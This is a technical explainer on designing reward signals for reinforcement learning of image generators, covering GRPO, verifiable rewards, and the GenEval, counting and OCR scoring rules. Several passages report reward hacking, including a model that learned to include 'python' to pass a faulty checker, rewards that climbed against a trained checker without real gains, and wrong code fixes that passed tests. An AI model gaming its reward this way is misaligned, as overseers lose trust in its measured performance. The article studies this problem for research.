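# Designing reward signals for reinforcement learning of image generation models

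## How an image generator is trained on a reward

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt, such as "a photo of two apples", into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. After this training, its pictures are usually attractive but often get part of the prompt wrong. They may show three apples instead of two, a misspelt sign, or a cat on the wrong side of a chair. Reinforcement learning is a second round of training to reduce these errors. The generator, called the policy, draws several images for a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each image a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the generator to make it more likely to produce images like those with high rewards.

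The second round of training can target goals that captions rarely mention, such as a small file size. Asking for a small file in the prompt doesn't work, because hardly anyone captions a photograph with its size in kilobytes. However, a program can measure the size of any finished image. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used this measurement as the reward in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, and their generator learned to produce images that compress well.

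File size is an unusual reward because the number is exactly what is wanted. Most image rewards are proxy rewards, which are imperfect substitutes for what people want. For example, when a person wants two apples, the reward is the number of apples found by a detector, a network that locates named objects in an image and draws a box around each. Detectors make mistakes, and training raises the detector's count score whether or not the apples are there.

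### From noise to image

Most current generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models. Both start from random noise and reach a picture through a series of small steps.

To train a diffusion model, developers add random noise to real images and have the network predict the added noise. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the training objective as a plain squared error between the true noise and the prediction. To generate an image, the sampler, the program that runs the steps, starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network predicts, and repeats this tens of times. The network takes the prompt as input at every step.

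A flow-matching model learns a direction of travel instead. Take a real image $x_0$ and a sample of pure noise $x_1$, and draw a straight line between them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The network takes a point on the line as input and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. Generation starts at the noise end, $t=1$, and follows the predicted velocity back to $t=0$ in steps. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open model used in much of this research, takes 40 steps by default.

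*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two families "two sides of a coin". After some rescaling, each step in either family multiplies the network's output by a step size and adds the result to the current noisy image.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Black and colleagues treated image generation as a sequence of choices, the kind of problem reinforcement learning deals with. At each step, the state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image. The choice, or action, is the slightly cleaner image that comes next, and the policy is the probability distribution from which the sampler draws it. The reward is zero at every step except the last, when the scorer computes $r(x_0, c)$ from the finished image $x_0$ and the prompt $c$.

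It would be simpler to treat the whole image as one choice. The trouble is that the algorithm has to know how probable a choice was, and how that probability changes with the network's weights. For a whole image nobody can compute this exactly, since countless noisy paths could have led to it. A single step is easy: the sampler draws from a Gaussian (a bell curve) whose centre the network computes and whose width the sampler sets, so the probability has an exact formula. The direction in which to change the weights is then

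$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x_0,c)\, \sum_t \nabla \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward and $p_\theta$ is the probability of one step under weights $\theta$. The update makes every step that produced an image more probable, in proportion to that image's reward.

Giving every step the same share of the credit is crude. Liu, He and Li (2026) point out in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* that early steps determine the layout and late steps the fine detail. Their survey covers several fixes. DenseGRPO has the model predict the finished image at each intermediate step and rewards the improvement from one prediction to the next. TreeGRPO generates several images from the same half-finished one, so any difference in their rewards must come from the later steps.

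Some generators work more like language models, producing an image one token, or small coded piece, at a time. They fit the scheme more easily because each token is a choice and the network already outputs its probability. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, a 2025 survey, lists T2I-R1, SimpleAR and ReasonGen-R1 among the systems trained this way. Credit is assigned just as crudely here. In *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026), every token receives the same image-level signal.

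### Why flow models need added randomness

A flow-matching model normally follows a deterministic path, so the same starting noise and prompt always give the same image. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes reinforcement learning difficult for two reasons. The update needs the probability of each step, which takes a lot of computation when the path is deterministic, and the starting noise is the only source of variation for exploring different images from the same prompt.

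They solve this by adding fresh Gaussian noise at every step and correcting the direction of travel to compensate. Individual paths change, but in theory the distribution of images at every noise level stays the same. Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian, so the formula above applies.

The reward climbed slowly with the noise setting at 0.1 and faster at 0.7, but raising it to 1.0 brought no further gain. Far too much noise ruined the images, the reward dropped to zero and training failed. The same experiments showed that training images can be rough. Generating them in 10 steps instead of 40 made training more than four times faster, although 10-step images have drifting colours and blurred detail. Rough images are enough because the algorithm only needs to compare them with each other.

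The network cannot change the width of the added noise, which is a setting. As a result, the model cannot search more widely on a prompt where every attempt fails, as *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) observes.

### One GRPO update

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) was developed to train language models. Older algorithms train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO has no critic and instead generates several outputs for one prompt, then compares each output's reward with the group's average, which *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes as a relative ranking.

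Suppose the prompt asks for two apples and the reward starts at 1 and loses half a point for every apple missing or extra. The generator draws a group of four images (Flow-GRPO uses 24). They show two apples, one apple, three apples and none, so the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The algorithm turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $G$ images in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, a measure of spread. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.25, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125, and the square root of that is about 0.354. The advantages are therefore about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. (Software that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the spread gives ±1.22.)

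Next comes the update. Each step on the path to the two-apple image becomes more probable, and each step on the path to the empty one becomes less so. The middle two images have no effect at all. To keep a single batch from dragging the generator too far, GRPO tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a step's new probability and its old one, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

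Once $\rho$ has moved past a narrow band around 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, moving it further earns nothing.

The last ingredient is the KL penalty, a cost for moving the generator's output distribution away from that of the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, added it because a generator trained on a learned reward alone may overfit to that reward and lose skill that it had at the outset. The divergence between finished images has no computable form, so they add up the divergences of the individual steps, which can only overstate it. For two Gaussians of equal width each term is simple:

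$$D_{\text{KL}} = \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_\theta - \bar{x}_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}$$

The penalty at each step is the squared distance between the current model's average next image and the original model's, divided by twice the variance of the noise added in that step. Training subtracts this penalty, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, from the quantity it maximises.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty is worth using. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 for object and text rewards and 0.01 for a human-preference reward, and found that image quality or variety suffered without the penalty. Xue and colleagues saw little difference in performance with or without it and leave it out by default.

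### What a reward has to tell apart

If all four images show three apples, every reward is 0.5, every distance from the mean is zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026) avoids this by setting the advantages to zero when the spread is tiny, while other implementations keep the denominator from falling below a small positive number. Either way, the reward contributes nothing to the update. The same happens whenever all four rewards are equal, whether the images are all perfect or all blank.

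With a yes-or-no reward, all the rewards in a group often agree when the prompt is very easy or very hard for the generator. If the generator succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ rewards agree is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) notes. With groups of 24 and a prompt that the generator gets right 1% of the time, about 79% of groups contain no success and are wasted. This waste matters because such training runs often take thousands of GPU hours, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *OP-GRPO*. Their method keeps the best past image for a prompt and adds it to later groups. On average, it matched Flow-GRPO's final performance with about a third of the training steps.

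Partial credit also helps, but only for the parts of the reward that vary within a group of images. Zhang and Liu give the example of a reward that grants some credit for drawing both requested objects and the rest only if they are placed correctly. If no image in the group has the right placement, the group can train the generator to draw both objects but not to place them. The generator may still learn placement from other prompts, because the same network handles them all. On 31 spatial prompts where the original model had failed in all 32 tries, the trained model succeeded 93% of the time, and none of those prompts had been in its training set.

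A reward has to separate images generated for the same prompt. A scorer that only tells hard prompts from easy ones is useless here, because subtracting the group's mean removes every difference between prompts. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines a generator's "self-confidence", meaning how accurately it recovers noise mixed into its own finished image. This is a plausible reward because a generator might be more confident about images that fit the prompt. Among images of the same prompt, however, confidence mostly tracked simplicity. Its correlation with visual complexity, measured by compressed file size, was about −0.75. It ranked the correct image above the incorrect one in 48% of pairs, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

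Training on this reward lowered the generator's score on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark that uses a detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions, from 0.687 to 0.474. The images also became visibly plainer. The paper's replacement reward compares how well the generator recovers the noise with and without the prompt. It ranks 60% of pairs correctly, and training on it alone raised the GenEval score slightly, to 0.706.

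Dividing by the group's own spread can also amplify noise in the scorer. Rewards of 0.51, 0.505, 0.505 and 0.50 produce the same advantages as 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If a difference of a hundredth of a point is just noise, the generator trains on it as strongly as on a real difference. Lee and colleagues note that Flow-GRPO's code partly avoids this by dividing by the spread of the whole batch of prompts. If that spread were 0.35, the highest and lowest rewards in the near-identical group would get advantages of only about ±0.014.

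### Policy gradients and reward gradients

In all the formulas above, the reward is a plain number. Policy-gradient methods like these do not depend on how that number is produced. It can come from a detector and a counting rule, a text reader, a file-size check or a person pressing buttons.

The other method works when the reward comes from a neural network that reads pixels. Backpropagation can then calculate how each pixel should change to raise the reward, and carry that information through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Each image therefore provides far more guidance than a single number would. But the computer must hold the intermediate results of many steps in memory, and the long chain of calculations can become numerically unstable. Fan and colleagues chose policy gradients for these two reasons. The reward must also be differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly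 when the image changes slightly. A count of apples jumps from one to two, so it can't show how to change the pixels unless it is replaced with a smooth substitute.

When the reward is differentiable, policy-gradient methods and backpropagation through the reward can produce similar scores. Xue and colleagues trained an older Stable Diffusion model to raise HPS-v2.1, a score learned from human preferences. The score rose from 0.239 to 0.365 with their policy-gradient method and to 0.357 with ReFL, which backpropagates through the reward. Because both methods were trained on HPS-v2.1, these figures show how well they raise that score and don't establish how good the images are.

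### The algorithms since 2023

Later work built on two methods from May 2023, DDPO and DPOK. Black and colleagues trained DDPO on up to 398 prompts at once. DPOK used the same sequence of decisions, added the KL penalty, and mostly trained a separate model for each prompt. In May 2025, Flow-GRPO and Xue and colleagues' DanceGRPO introduced group comparison and extended the approach to flow-matching models. Xue and colleagues report that the earlier methods became unstable beyond small sets of prompts; their own training runs all used more than 10,000 prompts. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* counted more than 200 follow-up papers by March 2026.

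*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, September 2025) began a different line of work by training only on finished images and their rewards, instead of treating generation as a sequence of decisions. It adds noise to those images, as in ordinary training, and steers the network towards the better ones and away from the worse ones. The method doesn't use the probability of each sampling step, so the sampler needs no added randomness. Zheng and colleagues report that training is 3 to 25 times more efficient than with Flow-GRPO, depending on the task. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the idea to generators that predict an average velocity over a stretch of the path. Like GRPO, DiffusionNFT subtracts the group's average from every reward, so a scorer that cannot separate images of the same prompt is of little use to either method.

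## What makes a reward verifiable, and why answer checking carries over poorly to images

Many language models now learn maths and programming from simple automatic checks. For a maths question with a known answer, a program compares the model's answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The check replaces the reward model, a network trained to output a reward.

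In *Tulu 3*, the smaller of the two main models improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on school maths problems and from 81.1% to 82.4% on a test of checkable instructions. Adding a reward model's scores to the check made the results noisier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR, partly because the reward takes few resources to compute and researchers widely assumed that it was hard to game.

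### A definition

A verifiable reward is a reward that a program computes by checking an output against an explicit requirement. Someone has to write the requirement down before the model produces the output, and the check has to follow a fixed rule. In the simplest case, with output $y$ and requirement $q$,

$$r(y,q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a(y)$ is the answer that the program extracts from the output. *Visual-RFT* (2025) applies this all-or-nothing rule to questions about images. Partial credit is also possible. *AV-Reasoner* (2025) trains a model to count things in videos and bases the reward on the relative error, so that answering 9 when the truth is 10 costs less than answering 5. (When the truth is 0, relative error would divide by zero, and the reward goes back to right or wrong.)

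The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition maths, where the checker needs "privileged information", namely the correct answer. The AI researcher Jason Wei describes an answer key as work done in advance. His essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that checking a competition answer is trivial with the key, even if finding the answer took days.

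### Counting cups and drawing cups

Suppose a maths question has the stored answer 1/2. The model writes out its reasoning and marks its final answer so that a program can find it. *Vero* (2026), a training recipe for models that answer questions about images, describes a typical comparison, in which the program converts both answers to lower case, strips the spaces and looks for an exact match. A maths library can also parse and compare the two answers as expressions, so that a correct answer in different notation can still earn the reward.

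Answers to visual questions can be checked the same way. The model is given a photo and asked "how many cups are in this photo?", and the stored answer is 4. *OThink-MR1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, on about a hundred counting questions. The model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 64.5% with ordinary GRPO, and to 76.5% with a KL penalty that started weak and grew stronger during training.

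The program that computes this reward compares one short piece of text with another and never opens the photo. Somebody already looked at the photo when preparing the question. *Vero* even tells a language model that judges some of the answers that the conversation "involves an image that is not shown to you", and that it should trust the stored answer about anything visual.

Now reverse the task and ask an image generator to draw four cups. The 4 is still available, since it is in the prompt. What the program lacks is the other number. The generator outputs a grid of pixels, and something has to look at those pixels and count:

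$$\hat{n} = D(y), \qquad r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{n} = 4 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $D$ is usually a detector. Comparing $\hat{n}$ with 4 is as exact as before, but $\hat{n}$ may be wrong. The detector might count a cup's reflection as a second cup, or miss a cup behind a teapot. An answer key can't supply the correct counts in advance, because each update of the generator needs new images, and the cups in each image can be counted only after it is generated.

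### Why answer checking works, and where images fall short

Checking answers works well in maths because four conditions hold at once:

1. There is a reference to compare with.
2. The comparison is nearly exact.
3. Passing the check is most of what the user wants.
4. The checker stays accurate on the outputs that training produces.

Consider four image prompts: "four cups", "a shop sign reading OPEN LATE", "a cat to the left of a chair" and "a melancholy street".

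The prompt states the number of cups and the words on the sign, so a checker has a reference for both. Checking "left of" first requires deciding whether it means the viewer's left or the chair's own left, and how far over the cat must be. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for drawings of simple shapes. It takes the average horizontal position of each group of shapes and requires a minimum gap between the two averages, with partial credit for a smaller gap. The rule is explicit, but a programmer had to choose the minimum gap.

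A request for a melancholy street has no correct answer to store and check against. A checklist of rain, dusk and empty pavements would be unreliable, because a rainy street at dusk can look cosy and a sunny one full of shuttered shops can look sad. A reference picture wouldn't help much either, since a good image of a melancholy street could differ from it in nearly every pixel. Reference pictures work when the task is to copy something. *Chart Specification* (2026) trains models to write code that redraws a given chart, and its reward measures how closely the new chart's structure matches the original's.

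Counts and signs are harder to check at the comparison step. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based maths checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct. A cup count can only be as accurate as the detector that finds the cups. For the sign, a program has to transcribe the drawn letters before they can be compared with "OPEN LATE". This problem doesn't arise when the task is to read a sign instead of drawing one. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026), for example, uses exact match with a stored transcript to reward a model for reading text in images. Checking the cat and the chair takes two correct detections, plus the rule about the gap.

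The only way to measure melancholy in an image is to have a model judge it, usually a vision-language model (a VLM judge). In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked such judges to choose between two images that people had already compared. On one large collection of these pairs, a judge with 8 billion parameters agreed with the human choice 62% of the time, and one with 32 billion did so 64% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the pairs test general preference rather than mood and people often disagree about them, but they are far below 99%.

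Even a perfect detector would not measure most of what makes a picture good. Someone who asks a maths question mainly wants the right answer, although checking only the answer also passes lucky answers from bad reasoning. A person who asks for a picture of four cups also wants the picture to be decent, and counting the cups doesn't measure that. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with visible defects, such as warped or merged objects. A detector-based reward gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, scored the clean image higher in 46, and scored the defective one higher in 13.

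The ties may not be detector errors, because a warped chair is still a chair. But a tie gives GRPO no signal that favors the clean image. The sign and the cat have the same problem, since correct letters on a blank background would pass, as would a cat pasted crudely beside a chair. For the melancholy street, a detector could confirm that there is a street but not that it looks melancholy.

The checker also has to stay accurate during training. Reinforcement learning moves the generator towards whatever scores well, including images the scorer wrongly rates highly. A rule that compares short answers is hard to exploit this way, because if the stored answer is 4, the model has to write 4 or something the rule treats as equal to it. An image has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and some arrangements of them may be detected as a cup without looking like one. Text readers and VLM judges have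 the same weakness because they also work from pixels. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem in text, where a checker that judged answers without a stored reference caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. An image scorer also has to judge each new output without a stored reference, so high accuracy measured before training may not last.

Wei's essay lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, and checking is fast, works on many solutions at once, has little noise, and can rank solutions by quality. Image scorers have several of these properties, since a detector can process many images quickly and most scorers can give graded scores. They do worse on noise, which Wei defines as a loose connection between the score and the solution's real quality. There is also little agreement about what counts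 as a good depiction of a mood. The list doesn't separately include whether a score stays accurate while a model is trained on it, which may be the hardest requirement to meet for images.

### How often answer checkers are wrong

The contrast so far is slightly overstated, because checkers for language models also make many mistakes. The maths checkers that Huang and colleagues tested rarely accepted a wrong answer, but on average they rejected 14% of correct ones, rising to 22% on a harder set of questions. A rule may fail to match 3 hours with 180 minutes, or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. The problem was worse for more capable models, because they can solve questions whose answers take more complicated forms.

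Other studies also found that answer checkers reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that *TinyV* (2025) found 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers to be correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote thousands of correct answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and the four checkers it tested accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One of the four also had a bug that made it accept wrong answers. It allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand, so an answer that was off by one passed whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

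Some of these disagreements have no purely mechanical solution. *AutoVerifier* (2026) notes that whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question and the marking standard. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that using a strong language model as the checker matters much more when answers are harder to verify than plain numbers.

Unit tests for code can also be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a benchmark of 500 real software fixes. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an OpenAI model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a working fix that used any other name failed. The 59.4% figure is not an estimate for the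 whole benchmark, because the audit concentrated on problems the model struggled with. The flawed problems make up about 16% of all 500, which is a minimum because nobody audited the rest.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass, and human reviewers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark. These audits cover benchmarks rather than training runs, but RLVR relies on the same kind of test. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an automated attacker found a wrong fix that still passed for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried.

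How much damage do these errors do? Gupta and Joshi give a useful formula for the simplest case. Let $\rho^+$ be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer and $\rho^-$ the chance that it rejects a right one. If the errors are random, a right answer earns more than a wrong one by an average of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

$J$ is 1 for a perfect checker and 0.85 for one that accepts 1% of wrong answers and rejects 14% of right ones. The second checker gives a weaker signal, but it still favours right answers. When $J$ is zero, the reward carries no information, and when $J$ is negative, the reward favours wrong answers. GRPO also divides by the group's spread, which adds a further factor.

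Models can learn from checkers that make many random errors. In one experiment in the survey, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the training questions, which lowered $J$ to 0.2. The trained model still scored 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% after training on clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped.

Errors that the model can learn to trigger are far more dangerous. In another experiment, the checker also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", so the model could earn the reward without solving the problem. Its final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct.

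It therefore matters a great deal whether a checker errs by rejecting good answers or by accepting bad ones. A maths rule that rejects "180 minutes" wastes a good answer, but it doesn't let the model earn rewards for bad ones. Neural-network checkers more often err by accepting. When Huang and colleagues had a general language model recheck the answers a rule had rejected, the average score on maths tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then trained a checker specifically for the job. It was more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but the model being trained learned to exploit its errors, and that model's rewards kept rising without a matching improvement in a stronger judge's scores.

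An image scorer is usually a network that interprets the output, so it is much more like this trained checker than like a maths rule, though I think the comparison has limits.

Weak checks do not always cause harm. In one coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky tests inflated the training reward, but accuracy on new problems stayed the same.

### Checkable and uncheckable tasks

Some image requirements, such as file size, can be checked exactly. Li and colleagues added others by limiting their prompts to coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background. An ordinary program can find these shapes by colour and outline, without a neural network. For these prompts there is a reference and the comparison is close to exact, so answer checking can sometimes work for images.

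Some text can't be checked exactly either. Wei gives the example of an essay, where checking every statement may take longer than writing it. Kao and colleagues contrast maths and code, which have objective answers, with open-ended generation. To score open-ended writing, researchers often use a rubric, a list of separate criteria, and have a language model decide which ones the text meets.

Rubrics run into the same problems as image scorers. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run on medical questions with a weak judge. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. This share did not show the same trend with a stronger judge. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they still preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's on 78% of prompts. The stronger judge applied the rubric more accurately,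 but the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

It is therefore more useful to divide tasks by whether they can be checked than by whether they produce text or images. A melancholy poem is about as hard to score as a picture of a melancholy street. Text and images still differ when the requirement is explicit. A program can check "use the word cup four times" by searching the text, but to check "draw four cups" it has to interpret the picture before it can count anything. Object counts, written signs and spatial relations such as "left of" fall between checkable and uncheckable tasks, because people can easily agree on the requirement but the image is difficult for a program to read.

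### What carries over from language models

The training algorithm carries over easily, since GRPO requires only a number for each output. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *BLIP3o-NEXT*, built a generator that produces an image as 729 tokens, which a diffusion model then turns into a finished picture. They froze the diffusion model and trained the token-producing part with GRPO, much as they would a language model, so they could reuse existing software. They used the GenEval check as the reward in one experiment and a text reader in the other, and both rewards rose during training. They conclude that the central challenge "lies in metric design rather than the RL algorithm itself".

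As Gupta and Joshi note, GRPO makes the outputs a checker accepts more likely, including those it accepts by mistake. Moving from maths to images therefore means finding a new checker and measuring its errors, even when the rest of the training code stays the same.

Researchers also use the word "verifiable" loosely for images. Chen and colleagues call the GenEval and text-reading rewards verifiable and list them separately from "model-based" rewards, although GenEval relies on a detector, which is a trained model. *Think over Trajectories* (2026) presents Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO as extensions of RLVR to images and video, with rewards from "automatic evaluators". That description includes scores learned from human preferences, which check no explicit requirement. But Hong and colleagues say visual rewards are often non-verifiable, and Li and colleagues write that image generation had no equivalent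 of the code-checked rewards used for text.

Much of this disagreement comes from treating detection and comparison as one step. In the GenEval reward, a detector counts the cups in the image, and a rule compares that count with the prompt. The comparison is exact, but the count may be wrong. Its accuracy depends on the detector, the objects in the prompt and how far training has already changed the images.

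## Rules for object counts, colours and written text

GenEval tests image generators on 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of four giraffes" or "a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign". The prompts follow fixed templates, so a program can determine exactly which objects, numbers and colours each one requires. When developers use the benchmark's checker to score images during training, the score is called the GenEval reward.

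### How the checker works

Take the prompt with the giraffe and the stop sign. The checker first runs a detector called MaskFormer, which learned from COCO, a collection of labelled photographs covering 80 kinds of object. The detector returns a label, a box and an outline for each object it finds. To name a colour, the checker takes the part of the image inside the box and blanks out the background. It then passes the result to CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and keeps the best match among ten colour names. Finally, fixed rules compare the objects, numbers and colours with the prompt. (For prompts about position, the rules compare the coordinates of two boxes.)

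As a benchmark, GenEval passes or fails each image. Liu and colleagues added partial credit when they used GenEval as a reward in Flow-GRPO. On a colour prompt, an image earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colours are right too.

### Scoring a wrong count

For counting prompts, Flow-GRPO's reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

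where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number the detector finds. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes. An image with five is off by one in four and earns 0.75. An image with eight earns 0, the same as an image with none. Nine giraffes earn −0.25, because the formula as printed has no floor at zero. The minus sign does no harm in itself, since GRPO only looks at how far a reward lies from the group's average.

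All-or-nothing scoring would give 1 for exactly four giraffes and 0 for any other number. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, use an exponential rule instead:

$$r = e^{-|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}$$

Each extra or missing object cuts this reward by about 63%. The table compares the three rules on a group of four images showing four, five, eight and nine giraffes. It lists each image's reward, then its advantage when GRPO divides by the group's own spread.

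| Giraffes drawn | Flow-GRPO's rule | All-or-nothing | Exponential rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 (+1.21) | 1 (+1.73) | 1.000 (+1.62) |
| 5 | 0.75 (+0.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.368 (+0.05) |
| 8 | 0.00 (−0.73) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.018 (−0.82) |
| 9 | −0.25 (−1.21) | 0 (−0.58) | 0.007 (−0.85) |

The rules disagree most about the image with five giraffes. Flow-GRPO's rule reinforces it more than half as strongly as the correct image, all-or-nothing scoring discourages it as much as the image with nine, and the exponential rule has little effect on it either way. The scoring of near misses matters most early in training, when a group may contain no correct image and the generator would learn nothing from all-or-nothing scoring. Once most of the group is correct, an image with five giraffes scores below the group average under all three rules.

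The two rules also differ at larger counts. If the prompt specifies ten objects and the detector finds nine, the reward is 0.9 under Flow-GRPO's rule and 0.37 under the exponential one. The exponential rule therefore penalizes the generator much more for the detector's mistakes. If the image does contain ten objects and the detector misses one, the reward falls by 0.63 instead of 0.1.

### Scoring a misspelt sign

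For written text, an optical character recognition (OCR) program takes the detector's place. It transcribes the letters in the image, and Flow-GRPO's reward compares the transcript with the words in the prompt:

$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\ 0\right)$$

Here $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the length of the requested text, and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the text in the image into the requested text. If a sign should read OPEN and the image shows OPFN, one substitution fixes it, so the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. One wrong letter in a 20-letter text lowers the reward by only 0.05. *POCA* (2026) uses edit distance because scoring whole sentences usually gives partly correct text a zero.

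Small differences in the formula can change the reward a lot. If the generator writes OPENING instead of OPEN, three letters must be deleted, so the formula above gives 0.25. POCA divides by the length of the longer string, which gives 1 − 3/7, or about 0.57. The code released with Flow-GRPO gives 1. As Zhang and Liu explain, it sets the edit distance to zero whenever the requested text appears anywhere in the transcript. Under this rule, a generator can write the word several times without lowering its reward. The code also ignores capitals and spaces.

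*Mage-Flow* (2026), which describes a more recent generator, uses a similar rule for prompts that include several pieces of text to render. It scores each piece against its closest match in the image and uses the average score as the reward. *TextPecker* (2026) matches individual words before measuring edit distance, because an image may contain all the right words in a different order from the prompt.

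OCR programs are designed to read untidy letters, so they may correctly read an E with a missing stroke and give the generator full credit for a malformed letter. TextPecker therefore uses a model that marks missing and extra strokes. *TextAlign* (2026) has a VLM answer separate yes-or-no questions about the text as a whole, its words and its letter shapes. To penalise misplaced text, Zhou and colleagues multiply the text score by the fraction of the text's area that lies inside the intended object, so a correctly spelt word that hangs halfway off its sign scores 0.5.

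### What training on these rewards achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward. They generated the training prompts with the benchmark's own scripts and removed any that matched a test prompt, even if the two objects came in a different order. They set each category's share of the prompts according to how well the original model did on it. The table gives these shares and the scores before and after training. "Two colours" means prompts that give each of two objects its own colour. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the model trained on 60 kinds of object and then drew 20 others.

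| Category | Parts of the training mix | Score before and after | Score on new objects, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 7 | 0.24 → 0.99 | 0.26 → 0.84 |
| Counting | 5 | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.53 → 0.86 |
| Two colours | 3 | 0.52 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.77 |
| One colour | 1 | 0.81 → 0.92 | 0.87 → 0.97 |
| Two objects | 1 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.73 → 0.94 |
| One object | 0 | 0.98 → 1.00 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
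| Overall | | 0.63 → 0.95 | 0.64 → 0.90 |

The mix has no single-object prompts. The model already got 98% of them right, so most groups would have had identical rewards.

The improvement on new objects suggests that the model learned something about counting in general. Larger numbers were harder. A model trained on counts of two to four improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts asking for five or six objects, so it still got more than half of them wrong. The gains were smaller on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships. The score for numbers rose from 0.59 to 0.68 and the score for colours from 0.80 to 0.84.

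For the text reward, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 20,000 training prompts and 1,000 test prompts, each asking for a sign with particular words on it. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.92. "Accuracy" here means the average reward, not the share of signs that were correct. Zhang and Liu tested 200 of the prompts with 32 images each and found an average reward of 0.92 after training, but the OCR program read back the exact requested text in only 64% of the images, up from 19% before training. The other 36% had at least one mistake, or at least one letter that the OCR program misread.

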